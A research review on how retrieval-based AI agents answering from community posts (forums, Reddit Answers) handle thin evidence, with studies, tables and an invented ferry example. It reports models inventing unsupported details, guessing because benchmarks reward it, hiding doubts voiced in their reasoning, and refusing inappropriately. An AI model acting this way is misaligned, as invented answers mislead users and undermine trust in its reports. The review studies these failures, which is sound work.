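# When community evidence runs out: unsupported answers from retrieval-based AI agents, and how agents should state the limits of what they found

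## How an agent answers from community posts, and what thin evidence means

A retrieval-grounded agent is a language model connected to a search tool. Given a question, it searches a collection of text, possibly several times, and writes an answer meant to be based on the results. Some of these agents use community evidence, meaning the posts, comments, reviews and answers that ordinary users write in forums and on question-and-answer sites. One example is Reddit Answers, which Reddit launched in December 2024.

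An agent that answers from community posts can do well when many people have written about the topic, but often few or none have. The model can still write a fluent answer from its own knowledge, meaning what it learned in training rather than what it just retrieved, and the answer may not show which parts came from users' posts. What the agent should do then depends on how posts reach the model and on how they can fail to answer a question.

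### What people want from community evidence

Community posts record what happened to particular people, whereas a manual or an encyclopedia gives one account of how a thing should work, and someone is responsible for keeping it correct. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) gives examples of what people ask online communities because official sources rarely cover it: how a diagnosis feels from week to week, whether a financial decision worked out for someone in similar circumstances, and how another parent handled the same trouble. One question may draw competing recommendations, and two communities that discuss the same problem may differ over what counts as good advice. An encyclopedia's editors would settle such a disagreement or cut it, but it is part of the value of community posts, since a reader choosing between two treatments or two neighbourhoods may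 want to see it.

However, nobody vouches for what community posts say. *Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) surveyed 56 people, of whom 43 used the Chinese platform RED to learn about health and 47 reported difficulties such as too much information or trouble judging its credibility. Some readers allow for this. In *Evidotes* (2026), a study that set Reddit health posts beside scientific papers, one participant read other users' accounts of helpful diet changes and decided not to follow them without scientific evidence. Readers can be this cautious about an agent's answer only when it makes clear that it relies on personal accounts.

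Researchers disagree about whether people still ask each other questions now that they can ask a chatbot. Aftabi and Farzi (2026), in *Enhancing Reliability in Community Question Answering with an Expert-Oriented RAG System*, write that users are abandoning question-and-answer sites for AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports no such decline on Reddit, based on a sample that includes 26 advice communities on subjects such as tax, immigration and car repair. Reddit has more than 25 billion posts and comments, according to Axios' *Reddit expands "community intelligence" ad strategy* (2026). Even so, a significant share of the questions on community sites never gets an answer (Aftabi and Farzi, 2026).

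### From a question to an answer

Take an invented case, with an invented ferry and invented posts. A traveller asks an agent whether a certain overnight ferry allows folding e-bikes.

The work starts long before she asks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, review the standard design, which builders know as retrieval-augmented generation. Software first cuts the collected posts into passages of a workable size. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the traveller's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity,

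$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|},$$

where $q$ is the vector of the query and $p$ that of a passage. A value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction. The system takes the few passages with the highest values, places them in the model's prompt next to the question, and the model writes an answer from the lot.

In *ConSearcher*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a plain pipeline of this kind as a baseline for their own tool. The baseline searched a year of Reddit's r/JapanTravel community (21,220 posts and 449,409 comments) and fetched the five passages closest to each query.

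Because the search ranks passages by their closeness to the query, it returns the top five however little the community has written on the subject. The model receives those five unless the builder has added a cut-off or some other check. Closeness measures similarity in meaning, so a passage about bicycles on ferries ranks close to a question about e-bikes on ferries whether or not it answers the question.

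Splitting posts into passages can separate them from the context that makes them useful. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about why the Philippines has so many typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the system ranked it low and the model never received it. Forum replies are probably especially prone to this problem. "Yes, they let me on with mine" is excellent evidence, but only alongside the question it answers. Vector search handles paraphrase well, but Tang and colleagues consider older keyword matching often safer for rare words such as proper names, so many systems use both. Without keyword matching, a system can confuse two ferry companies on neighbouring routes.

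The agent retrieves five texts for the traveller's question. In one, written three years ago, a passenger describes taking a folding e-bike on this ferry. Another is a comment that repeats that account. Two are about ordinary bicycles, and the last is about a different ferry company.

### What an agent adds

So far the designer has fixed the sequence of one query, one search and one answer. Tang and colleagues distinguish a pipeline from an agent by who controls that sequence. In an agent, the model chooses, while it works, whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model briefly reasons in writing about what information is still missing, writes a query, receives passages, and repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough.

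Much of the benefit comes from rewriting the query. A person's question and the post that answers it often share few words. The traveller types "folding e-bike", while a passenger may have written about getting "my Brompton electric" past the boarding staff. An agent can search for both, and for "battery" and "foot passenger" as well. Some systems also have the model write a hypothetical answer and search with that text, on the theory that a document resembles an answer more than a question. Tang and colleagues warn that the retriever will match the generated text whether or not the collection supports it. If the model's guess includes a rule about battery size, the search will favour posts about battery size.

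Repeated searching can make up for a badly worded first query, but it cannot find a post that nobody wrote. The model also decides when to stop searching, and it can stop too early or too late. Suppose three more searches in the ferry case return the same five texts.

### Unsupported and false

What goes wrong next is usually called hallucination, but researchers use the word for two different faults. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning changed. In work on machine translation and summarisation, a hallucination was output that the source text did not support, even if it happened to be true. As people began to ask language models questions without supplying a source text, the word came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. The paper gives the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street.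 If a model given that passage is asked where Holmes lives and replies that he is fictional and has no real address, a summarisation researcher would call the reply a hallucination, but a researcher in general question answering would not.

For a retrieval-grounded agent, the older sense is the useful one, and "unsupported claim" is a clearer name for it. An unsupported claim is a statement in the answer that the retrieved material does not back, whether or not it is true. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) further distinguishes whether the retrieved passages support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. A claim they neither support nor contradict may still be correct. Whether a claim is supported is therefore a separate question from whether it is true, and the ferry example includes each combination.

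| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the posts** | "A passenger took a folding e-bike aboard three years ago." The passenger's own account is among the five texts. | "Folding e-bikes travel free." The passenger wrote this, but the company has since brought in a fee. |
| **Unsupported** | "Passengers may not charge e-bike batteries in the cabins." The company has this rule, though none of the five texts mentions it. | "The car deck has charging points for e-bikes." None of the five texts mentions any, and the ship has none. |

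Some claims drawn from community posts will be supported but false, because users joke, misremember and repeat rumours. In 2024, Google's AI-written search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick, and the advice had a source. Google's *AI Overviews* attributed errors of that kind to sarcastic forum posts, and MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported that some of the strange results came from decade-old spoof comments.

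An unsupported claim is a problem even when it is true, because the reader cannot check it against the retrieved document and the same behaviour yields a wrong answer wherever the model's own knowledge is wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives an example in which the document mentions only *Hamlet* and the model, asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, answers correctly. This hardly matters for Shakespeare, but the model's knowledge of one ferry's boarding practice is likely to be poor, and its unsupported answers look the same in both cases.

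An answer can also be unsupported when it links to a source. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of legal research tools, has a category for answers that cite a real document that does not support the statement. Its example is a correct sentence about the right to same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police interrogation.

The definition of an error can change the measured error rate severalfold. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested a system built on GPT-5 with questions about European data protection law. They found at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 36.2% of its answers, and at least one contradicted claim in 5.3%. These figures need caution because, on French-language civil law, several systems scored higher on the narrower measure than on the broader one, which is impossible if the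 broader measure includes every answer counted by the narrower.

Keeping the two faults apart is also useful in practice because they require different checks. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that judging whether a statement is true requires an outside authority, while judging whether it matches the evidence requires only the statement and the evidence. Many questions people bring to communities have no such authority. For example, nobody publishes how strict the boarding staff are in practice, but a builder can still compare every sentence of an answer with the posts it is based on.

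### The kinds of thinness

Evidence is thin when the retrieved material holds too few direct, independent, current or fitting accounts to support the answer that the user asked for. Thinness is relative to the question. A single post is ample evidence that somebody once had a problem with a certain kettle, and very poor evidence that the kettle is unreliable. It takes six common forms:

- No posts: a ferry route opened last week and nobody has written about it.
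- Posts on a similar but different question: someone asks how to get red wine out of silk, and every reply concerns cotton.
- A single voice: one guest has reviewed the guesthouse.
- Copies of one voice: four comments pass on one camper's claim that the site closes in October.
- Old posts: the advice on filling in a visa form predates the current form.
- Posts by people unlike the asker: solo backpackers recommend a hostel to a family of five.

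When no posts address a question, the absence can be easy to miss because the search still returns the nearest passages it finds. Google uses the terms "data void" and "information gap" for subjects with little good content. Its account of the 2024 errors includes an odd query for which almost the only page on the subject was a satirical piece that a geological software company had republished, and the summary linked to that page.

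Under Aftabi and Farzi's test for similar but different questions, an old question can stand in for a new one only if every valid answer to the old one also answers the new one, at least in part. Shared vocabulary doesn't matter. "Yes, bring your bicycle, there are racks by the ramp" is a valid answer about bicycles, but it leaves open whether the company allows lithium batteries.

Copies deserve the most suspicion because they can make one source look like several. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts "evidence roots", or separate acts of finding something out. A repost or paraphrase shares the root of its original. Two people who each boarded the ferry and wrote about it provide two roots, even if they took the same crossing. Medical reviewers follow the same rule. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*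 (2026), they treat the study as the unit of evidence and link reports that come from the same study.

Language models do not reliably distinguish independent reports from copies of a single report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, backed either by one news report or by three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three copies, and the larger phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a rise that was not statistically significant. A note that all the reports were reprints of one story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate to zero but barely changed the rates of the two smaller models. Stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages may not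 hold for them, but the experiment gives builders good reason to test for the fault. Readers are unlikely to catch it. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) showed 78 American adults mock social media posts about 60 claims, and most were insensitive to whether the people who agreed had reached their view independently or from shared sources.

How much a post's age and fit matter depends more on the subject. Advice on folding a bicycle stays useful for as long as the bicycle lasts, while a boarding rule can change between seasons. Fit matters most when the answer depends on the asker's circumstances. Wu and colleagues imagine a budget backpacker who values a busy station for its transport links and a family who find the same station's crowds overwhelming. Each could post an honest, recent, first-hand account that would mislead the other.

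### Five texts, one witness

The traveller's five texts show several of these forms at once. Only one is a first-hand account that bears on her question, and it comes from a passenger who boarded three years ago. A comment repeats that passenger's story but adds no evidence. Two posts about ordinary bicycles may help with where to park or how to book, but they don't address batteries. The remaining post describes another company's rules. All five score well on similarity because they concern bikes and ferries, so a model that treats them as a body of opinion would appear to have a fair basis for an answer.

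In the retrieved material, a passenger reported taking a folding e-bike on this ferry three years ago, but nothing there establishes whether the company allows one today. An unanswered part of the question like this is called a coverage gap.

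## Why agents fill gaps instead of reporting them

The traveller's agent could report this coverage gap, but agents often write a fuller answer instead. The causes include what the search returns, how developers train and score models, and what happens when a model reasons or searches for longer. Researchers have tested some of these causes experimentally and only argued for others.

### Search results for a question nobody has answered

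A plain retrieval pipeline gives the model the nearest passages whether or not any of them contains the answer, and the prompt doesn't indicate which is the case. Leung and colleagues built a question-answering system like those companies use and classified its errors. In one example, they asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The collection didn't contain the answer, but some highly ranked passages mentioned New York, and the system named the New York Stock Exchange. In another, they asked how much Green Fields Co. raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing. If no post mentions a ban on e-bikes on the ferry, an agent could make the same mistake and tell the traveller that there is none.

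*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this situation using the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The searchable collection is the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The test has 300 questions whose answers appear only on pages created after that date, and 700 that the older pages do answer. Each question comes with a short story about a player. In one, a player riding a horse wants to know how many armour points copper horse armour would give. The older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but copper horse armour came later.

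For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, at least one of the five retrieved passages had supplied material for the question's story. Such a passage is on topic but lacks the fact needed to answer. When the researchers removed the stories, all ten models declined to answer more often. This changed both the prompt and the search query, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from retrieval. The result still matters for community agents, because people who ask for advice usually describe their circumstances, and those details bring up related posts.

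A text stating that nobody knows the answer might counteract this, but few such texts exist. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, or the question leaves out essential information. A second model sorted the texts that search returned for the unanswerable half, and only 13% to 22% of those texts indicated that the question had no answer.

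The six models in this comparison declined 89% to 99% of the unanswerable questions when every retrieved text indicated that the question couldn't be answered, but only 16% to 20% when every text seemed to support some answer. This difference does not prove that the texts caused the models to decline, since questions that attract such texts are probably more obviously unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten synthetic texts of this kind to the collection for every question, the average rate of correct declining rose from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the added texts may have ranked too low or been outnumbered by ordinary texts. Community collections probably contain even fewer natural examples, since a person who doesn't know whether the ferry takes e-bikes has little reason to reply.

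### How models respond to passages that lack the answer

A model could still read its passages and notice what is missing. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models did so. It defines the retrieved material as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that material. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. If the material is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, the context is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about his train journey from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

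The definition does not require the answer to be true, so it can be used while an agent is running, when nobody has the correct answer to compare with. But this also lets weak evidence count as sufficient context. If the passenger had written three years ago that the ferry allows folding e-bikes, that one old post would make the context sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of question and context by hand, according to whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. The pairs included hard cases in which the passages mention the right name but not the fact needed. Given instructions and one example, but not the correct answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels. The researchers then used it to label three larger sets. The FreshQA set had 452 questions about facts that change, with web pages chosen by hand to support the answers. The Musique and HotpotQA sets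 had 500 questions each, many of which require combining several facts. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but for only about 44% of those in each of the other two sets.

The main tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B. A language model graded each answer as correct, declined or wrong. The hand-labelled pairs give the clearest results, and the researchers also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on these. All five models date from 2024, so the percentages are best treated as historical.

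| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
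| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Every model declined at least half of the questions with insufficient context, so these models did respond to missing information, though far from reliably. With only 52 such pairs, small differences between models mean little. But on the larger sets, the researchers report that models gave wrong answers more often than they declined when the context was insufficient, especially for questions that required several facts.

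The strongest models also answered correctly between 35% and 62% of the time when they lacked sufficient context. Some of these answers came from the model's own knowledge, some came from passages that supplied part of the answer, and some were lucky guesses at questions with only two possible replies. Joren and colleagues count these as successes, which makes sense for trivia, but each is an unsupported claim when it comes from an agent that claims to report what travellers have posted. The e-bike question can only be answered yes or no, so an agent that guesses will often be right, and its builder may not notice that it is guessing.

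Declining every question with insufficient context would lose those correct answers, so Joren and colleagues proposed declining selectively. A second model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient, and the answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. A logistic regression combines the two into a predicted risk of error, and the system declines when the risk passes a threshold that the builder sets. With a stricter threshold, the system answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised Gemma's accuracy on answered HotpotQA questions by more than 10% at the strictest thresholds. It gave Gemma no improvement on Musique. The team also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 examples, a fifth of which had "I don't know" as the answer. The trained model declined at most about 2% of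 Musique questions, down from 11.8% before training.

People often cite the study for a different result, that models decline fewer questions when they are given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from declining 84.1% of questions without retrieval to 52% with it, GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence. The figures do not establish this, because a model should decline less when the passages contain the answer. The figures appear to come from FreshQA, where 77.4% of questions had sufficient context. A model that declined every question without passages, then answered exactly those with sufficient context, would have dropped from 100% to 22.6%, close to Gemini's 18.6%.

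The *DeclineCraft* test avoids this difficulty by counting declined answers only on questions that have no answer in the collection. On those questions, retrieval helped. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. The configurations correctly declined an average of 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages, and none got significantly worse. For example, Llama 3.3 70B invented a value of eight points for copper horse armour (the true figure is four) when it had no passages, but declined to answer when it had them. Passages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour can apparently make it easier to notice that copper is missing.

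Xie and colleagues found the opposite on their questions. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, averaged over nine models, but lowered the rate of correct declining on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Xie and colleagues let models search up to ten times, whereas the *DeclineCraft* figure comes from a single retrieval. Their questions also included some like "What is the capital of Georgia?", where the model should ask whether the user means the country or the American state. Search returns a good answer to one reading of that question, which makes the need to ask harder to notice. The ferry question is more like the *DeclineCraft* questions, where facts are missing, so a few related posts may help the agent notice the gap. The models in that test still mishandled more than four in ten of the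 unanswerable questions.

### Why training rewards a guess

Before a model receives a passage, its training has already shaped how it behaves when it lacks an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) separates the two main phases of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing many of them does not help with the next one. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little to learn from. Under the paper's assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appears exactly once. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The boarding practice of one ferry is probably a fact of this kind, so the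 model's own knowledge is a poor substitute for posts about it.

This result depends on calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Errors are still avoidable, because a system can decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, makes the same point.

The second phase turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Here Kalai and colleagues compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right. The expected scores are

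$$E[\text{guess}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p, \qquad E[\text{decline}] = 0.$$

Guessing wins whenever $p$ is above zero. A random birthday has a chance of 1 in 365 and still beats "I don't know". A guess at whether the ferry takes e-bikes does far better. The comparison changes if a wrong answer costs points. Suppose the exam's instructions set a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. Then a guess has a positive expected score only when

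$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t.$$

With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose that developers add such thresholds to the tests they already use. They examined ten well-known benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its grading guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score below a fair answer containing invented details.

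Adding a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search fails to settle the question, a guess might still score, while declining to answer can't.

The calculation is certain, but it describes only the best strategy for a model facing such a test, not how much any particular assistant's guessing came from its developers' pursuit of benchmark scores. The same four researchers published a version in *Nature* in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds a second source of pressure. People who rate answers often prefer confident ones, and reward models trained on those ratings inherit the preference.

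Some experimental evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A typical question asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of the second phase of training. Training on example answers, and then on pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, mostly raised how often the models correctly declined to answer. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can confirm as correct, lowered it.

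The drop in the last stage fits the argument about scoring. The earlier stages brought gains, but with an exception that matters when evidence is thin. When the supplied context lacked a key detail, the full course of training made models worse at declining to answer, and the sharpest drop came during training on example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few questions of this kind. These results come from one family of models, so they don't show that other developers' training has the same effects.

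### Doubts that never reach the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary assistants their developers had started from. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared a version of DeepSeek R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models declined less often even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which ought to give them a chance to notice missing information, but in several cases the model invented a problem's missing condition and then solved the problem.

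Raising the s1.1 model's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models process) improved its accuracy. But it declined to answer about as often as before on one set of mathematics problems, and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Models often mentioned the problem in their reasoning. When Kirichenko and colleagues graded the reasoning chains as well as the final answers, they found more expressions of uncertainty in the chains, followed by definite answers. Many current failures follow the same pattern. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out necessary information, and that a model can detect the gap and still fill it with a definite answer.

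Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's internal activations carry signals about whether its statements are accurate. They also reprint a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, in which the pretrained version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore contain information about its uncertainty that the user does not see. The comparison does not show how that information gets lost.

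The evidence against reasoning is mixed for newer models. Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models with reasoning on and off. Without retrieval, reasoning significantly lowered the rate of correctly declining to answer in eight models, by 14 percentage points on average, and raised it in none. With retrieved passages, the effect varied by model.

Much of the loss without retrieval consisted of answers that denied the question's premise. Models sometimes did the same with retrieved passages. Given five passages, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide zero points. Thakur and colleagues do not count such a reply as declining to answer, because the model had no grounds for saying that the item did not exist. A more lenient rule that does count it changes their finding about reasoning but not their findings about retrieval. The stricter rule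 suits community questions better, because the traveller would pack differently after reading "There is no charging rule" than after reading "Nobody in these posts mentions a charging rule".

### Searching again

Letting an agent search again when it finds nothing useful can make it less likely to decline when it should, although builders often expect more searching to make its answers safer. In Xie and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's o4-mini, correct declining kept falling as the researchers raised the limit from no searches to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions improved sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven. Raising the same model's reasoning effort from low to high reduced correct declining only slightly, from 46.6% to 45.4%, while the computing cost for each correct response nearly tripled.

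*DeclineCraft* found a similar pattern in more recent models. After the first five passages, Thakur and colleagues let each model decide whether it had enough information and request up to two more rounds of search. Correct declining fell from 56.4% to 46.4% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, which the older wiki pages did not cover. It then answered using a passage about Magma Cubes that it found through further searching. The ferry agent could make the same mistake with its post about another company's ferry.

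The cause of the fall is less clear. Extra rounds change the query and also give the model more text, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The prompt may also contribute, since the model has to judge whether the context is enough to answer rather than whether to answer at all. Adding both query rewriting and reranking, in which a second model reorders the passages by relevance, also made all 12 models tested correctly decline less often. When the collection lacks the answer, the closer matches these techniques are meant to retrieve may just be more convincing wrong ones.

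Earlier turns of a conversation can have a similar effect. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that ended in an unanswerable question. When all the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less likely to decline the last one as the conversation grew longer. When they were all unanswerable, its likelihood of declining stayed about the same or rose slightly.

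*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how a single earlier statement affected how often models declined to answer. If the assistant had already confidently asserted an answer, Gemma declined 31.9 percentage points less often when the evidence was neutral, and gpt-oss declined 6.7 points less often. When the user was insistent, gpt-oss declined 41.3 points more often, but the user's message also asked the model to confirm a claim, so pressure alone may not explain the increase. The effect of the assistant's own earlier statements is more worrying for a community agent. If the agent tells the traveller in its first reply that e-bikes are fine, that answer is already part of the conversation when she asks about batteries.

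### Inventing a detail to finish the task

Agents can also invent facts when no passage has misled them. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected situations in which agents working in simulated offices, websites and software projects tended to go wrong. Each situation was frozen just before the agent's decision and given to a range of models. In one group of situations, a simulated colleague asks the agent a question that its instructions and history do not answer. In one case, the agent was trying to get a list of people who had attended a company meeting, and the colleague asked which department had organised it. DeepSeek-chat named the engineering department, though it had no way of knowing. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the person who had assigned the task.

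Models invented an answer or otherwise failed to acknowledge the missing information in about 27% to 50% of these situations. DeepSeek-chat had the lowest rate, but the researchers could not test it on every case. Among the models with complete results, GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 32.3%. Zhang and colleagues chose situations that were likely to cause trouble, so we shouldn't expect the same rates in ordinary use. The model that did the grading also agreed with human reviewers only about 76% of the time.

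The researchers suggest that training models on open-ended conversation teaches them to fill in plausible details. This is an inference, because they did not compare models with and without such training. The failure is well documented, though, and it could easily occur in a community agent filling in a template with headings such as "Price", "Luggage" and "Charging", because a blank under a heading looks like unfinished work.

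### Why a more cautious model is not enough

Models from late 2026 differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never did. The Gemini models declined about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. When a wrong option replaced the correct one, all eight models declined somewhat more often, but the increase was statistically significant for only two.

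Much of the difference between these models was therefore in how readily they answered or declined in general, and whether a correct answer was available changed their behavior only modestly. Thakur and colleagues likewise found no significant link between how often a model correctly declined and its size or release date. A builder who switches to a more cautious model may get fewer invented answers about ferries but also more refusals to pass on what passengers did report.

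Instructions can change this behaviour without changing the model. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), once the prompt told models to stay within the supplied material, their main remaining failure was adding unsupported claims to parts of the answer that the material did cover.

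## What goes wrong in real community answers, and what it costs users

Laboratory tests can measure how often a model fills a gap in the evidence, but not what people receive from a live product. The fullest evidence on live products comes from an audit of Reddit Answers, in which Goyal and colleagues traced 30,000 answers back to their source posts. Moderators and journalists have also documented individual failures, both in Reddit Answers and in chatbots that search the open web.

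### Ten thousand questions and few refusals

Goyal and colleagues took their questions from posts made between August 2025 and July 2026 in 20 Reddit communities about money, health, law, work and family. Ten of the communities were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers. The other ten, including r/PersonalFinanceNZ, r/auslegal and r/MentalHealthUK, were smaller, with a median of 210,000. A language model condensed each post into a short question, such as "What are the best options for kids savings accounts?", because Reddit Answers refused about three-quarters of the full posts, mostly for their length. The researchers collected 500 questions from each community and submitted all 10,000 three times, with about five hours between runs.

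Reddit Answers refused about 1% of the questions in each run, nearly always the same ones. Some of the refusals the researchers quote cite safety or Reddit's policies. In others, the system responded as if the question were about itself. One reply was that an AI has no body and so can't go to the emergency room or experience anxiety, and another was that it does not make investments. None of the quoted refusals gives a lack of posts as the reason.

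This doesn't prove that Reddit Answers ignores thin evidence. The quoted refusals are only examples, and the researchers did not count how often each reason occurred or vary how much evidence existed. Every question came from a real Reddit post, so each had at least one relevant post in the collection. A 1% refusal rate could come from a system that never declines for lack of evidence or from a careful system that seldom lacks it.

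Requiring one relevant post is a weak test, though, because the post shows that somebody asked the question, and the filters the researchers list do not require a reply. The audit comes closest to testing thin evidence in its comparison of large and small communities.

### Different sources behind similar answers

To see how far two runs agreed, Goyal and colleagues compared the sets of posts that Reddit Answers retrieved for the same question. Their measure, the Jaccard overlap, divides the number of posts that the two sets share by the number that appear in either:

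$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. Agreement was lower for questions from small communities.

| | Questions from large communities | Questions from small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Median overlap of sources between two runs | 0.60 | 0.43 |
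| Typical similarity of the answer texts (cosine) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Retrieved posts that came from the question's own community | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| Questions for which the system retrieved the original post | 35.7% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed alike even when the sources changed, with a similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.33 for answers to two unrelated questions from the same community. A traveller who asks the same question twice to check the first reply may get much the same advice based on different posts. She may take the agreement as confirmation when the same model has merely written two similar texts.

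Nearly all the variation came from the search. For large-community questions, two runs gave almost word-for-word the same answer 89.6% of the time when they retrieved identical posts, but in only one of 8,657 pairs when the posts differed. A plausible reason small communities fare worse is that, when few posts match a question well, many poor matches score about equally and small changes determine which ones the system retrieves. The audit did not test this explanation.

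A typical answer also drew on posts from about seven communities. Roughly two-thirds of the posts retrieved for small-community questions came from communities larger than the one where the question began, while 61.8% of those retrieved for large-community questions came from smaller ones. Some of this difference is expected, because the smaller a community is, the more communities are larger than it. But relying on larger communities can still produce bad advice. For example, a user of r/PersonalFinanceNZ asked how long people were fixing their mortgage rates, and honest answers from American borrowers could be no use to someone in New Zealand.

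The audit's method probably caused part of this drift. The model that condensed the posts had instructions to remove nationality unless it was central to the question, so the example about children's savings accounts no longer mentions New Zealand, and nothing in it indicates which country's banks the asker could use. Users who name their country may get more local posts, but those who leave it out, as people used to asking a local forum often do, would run into the same problem.

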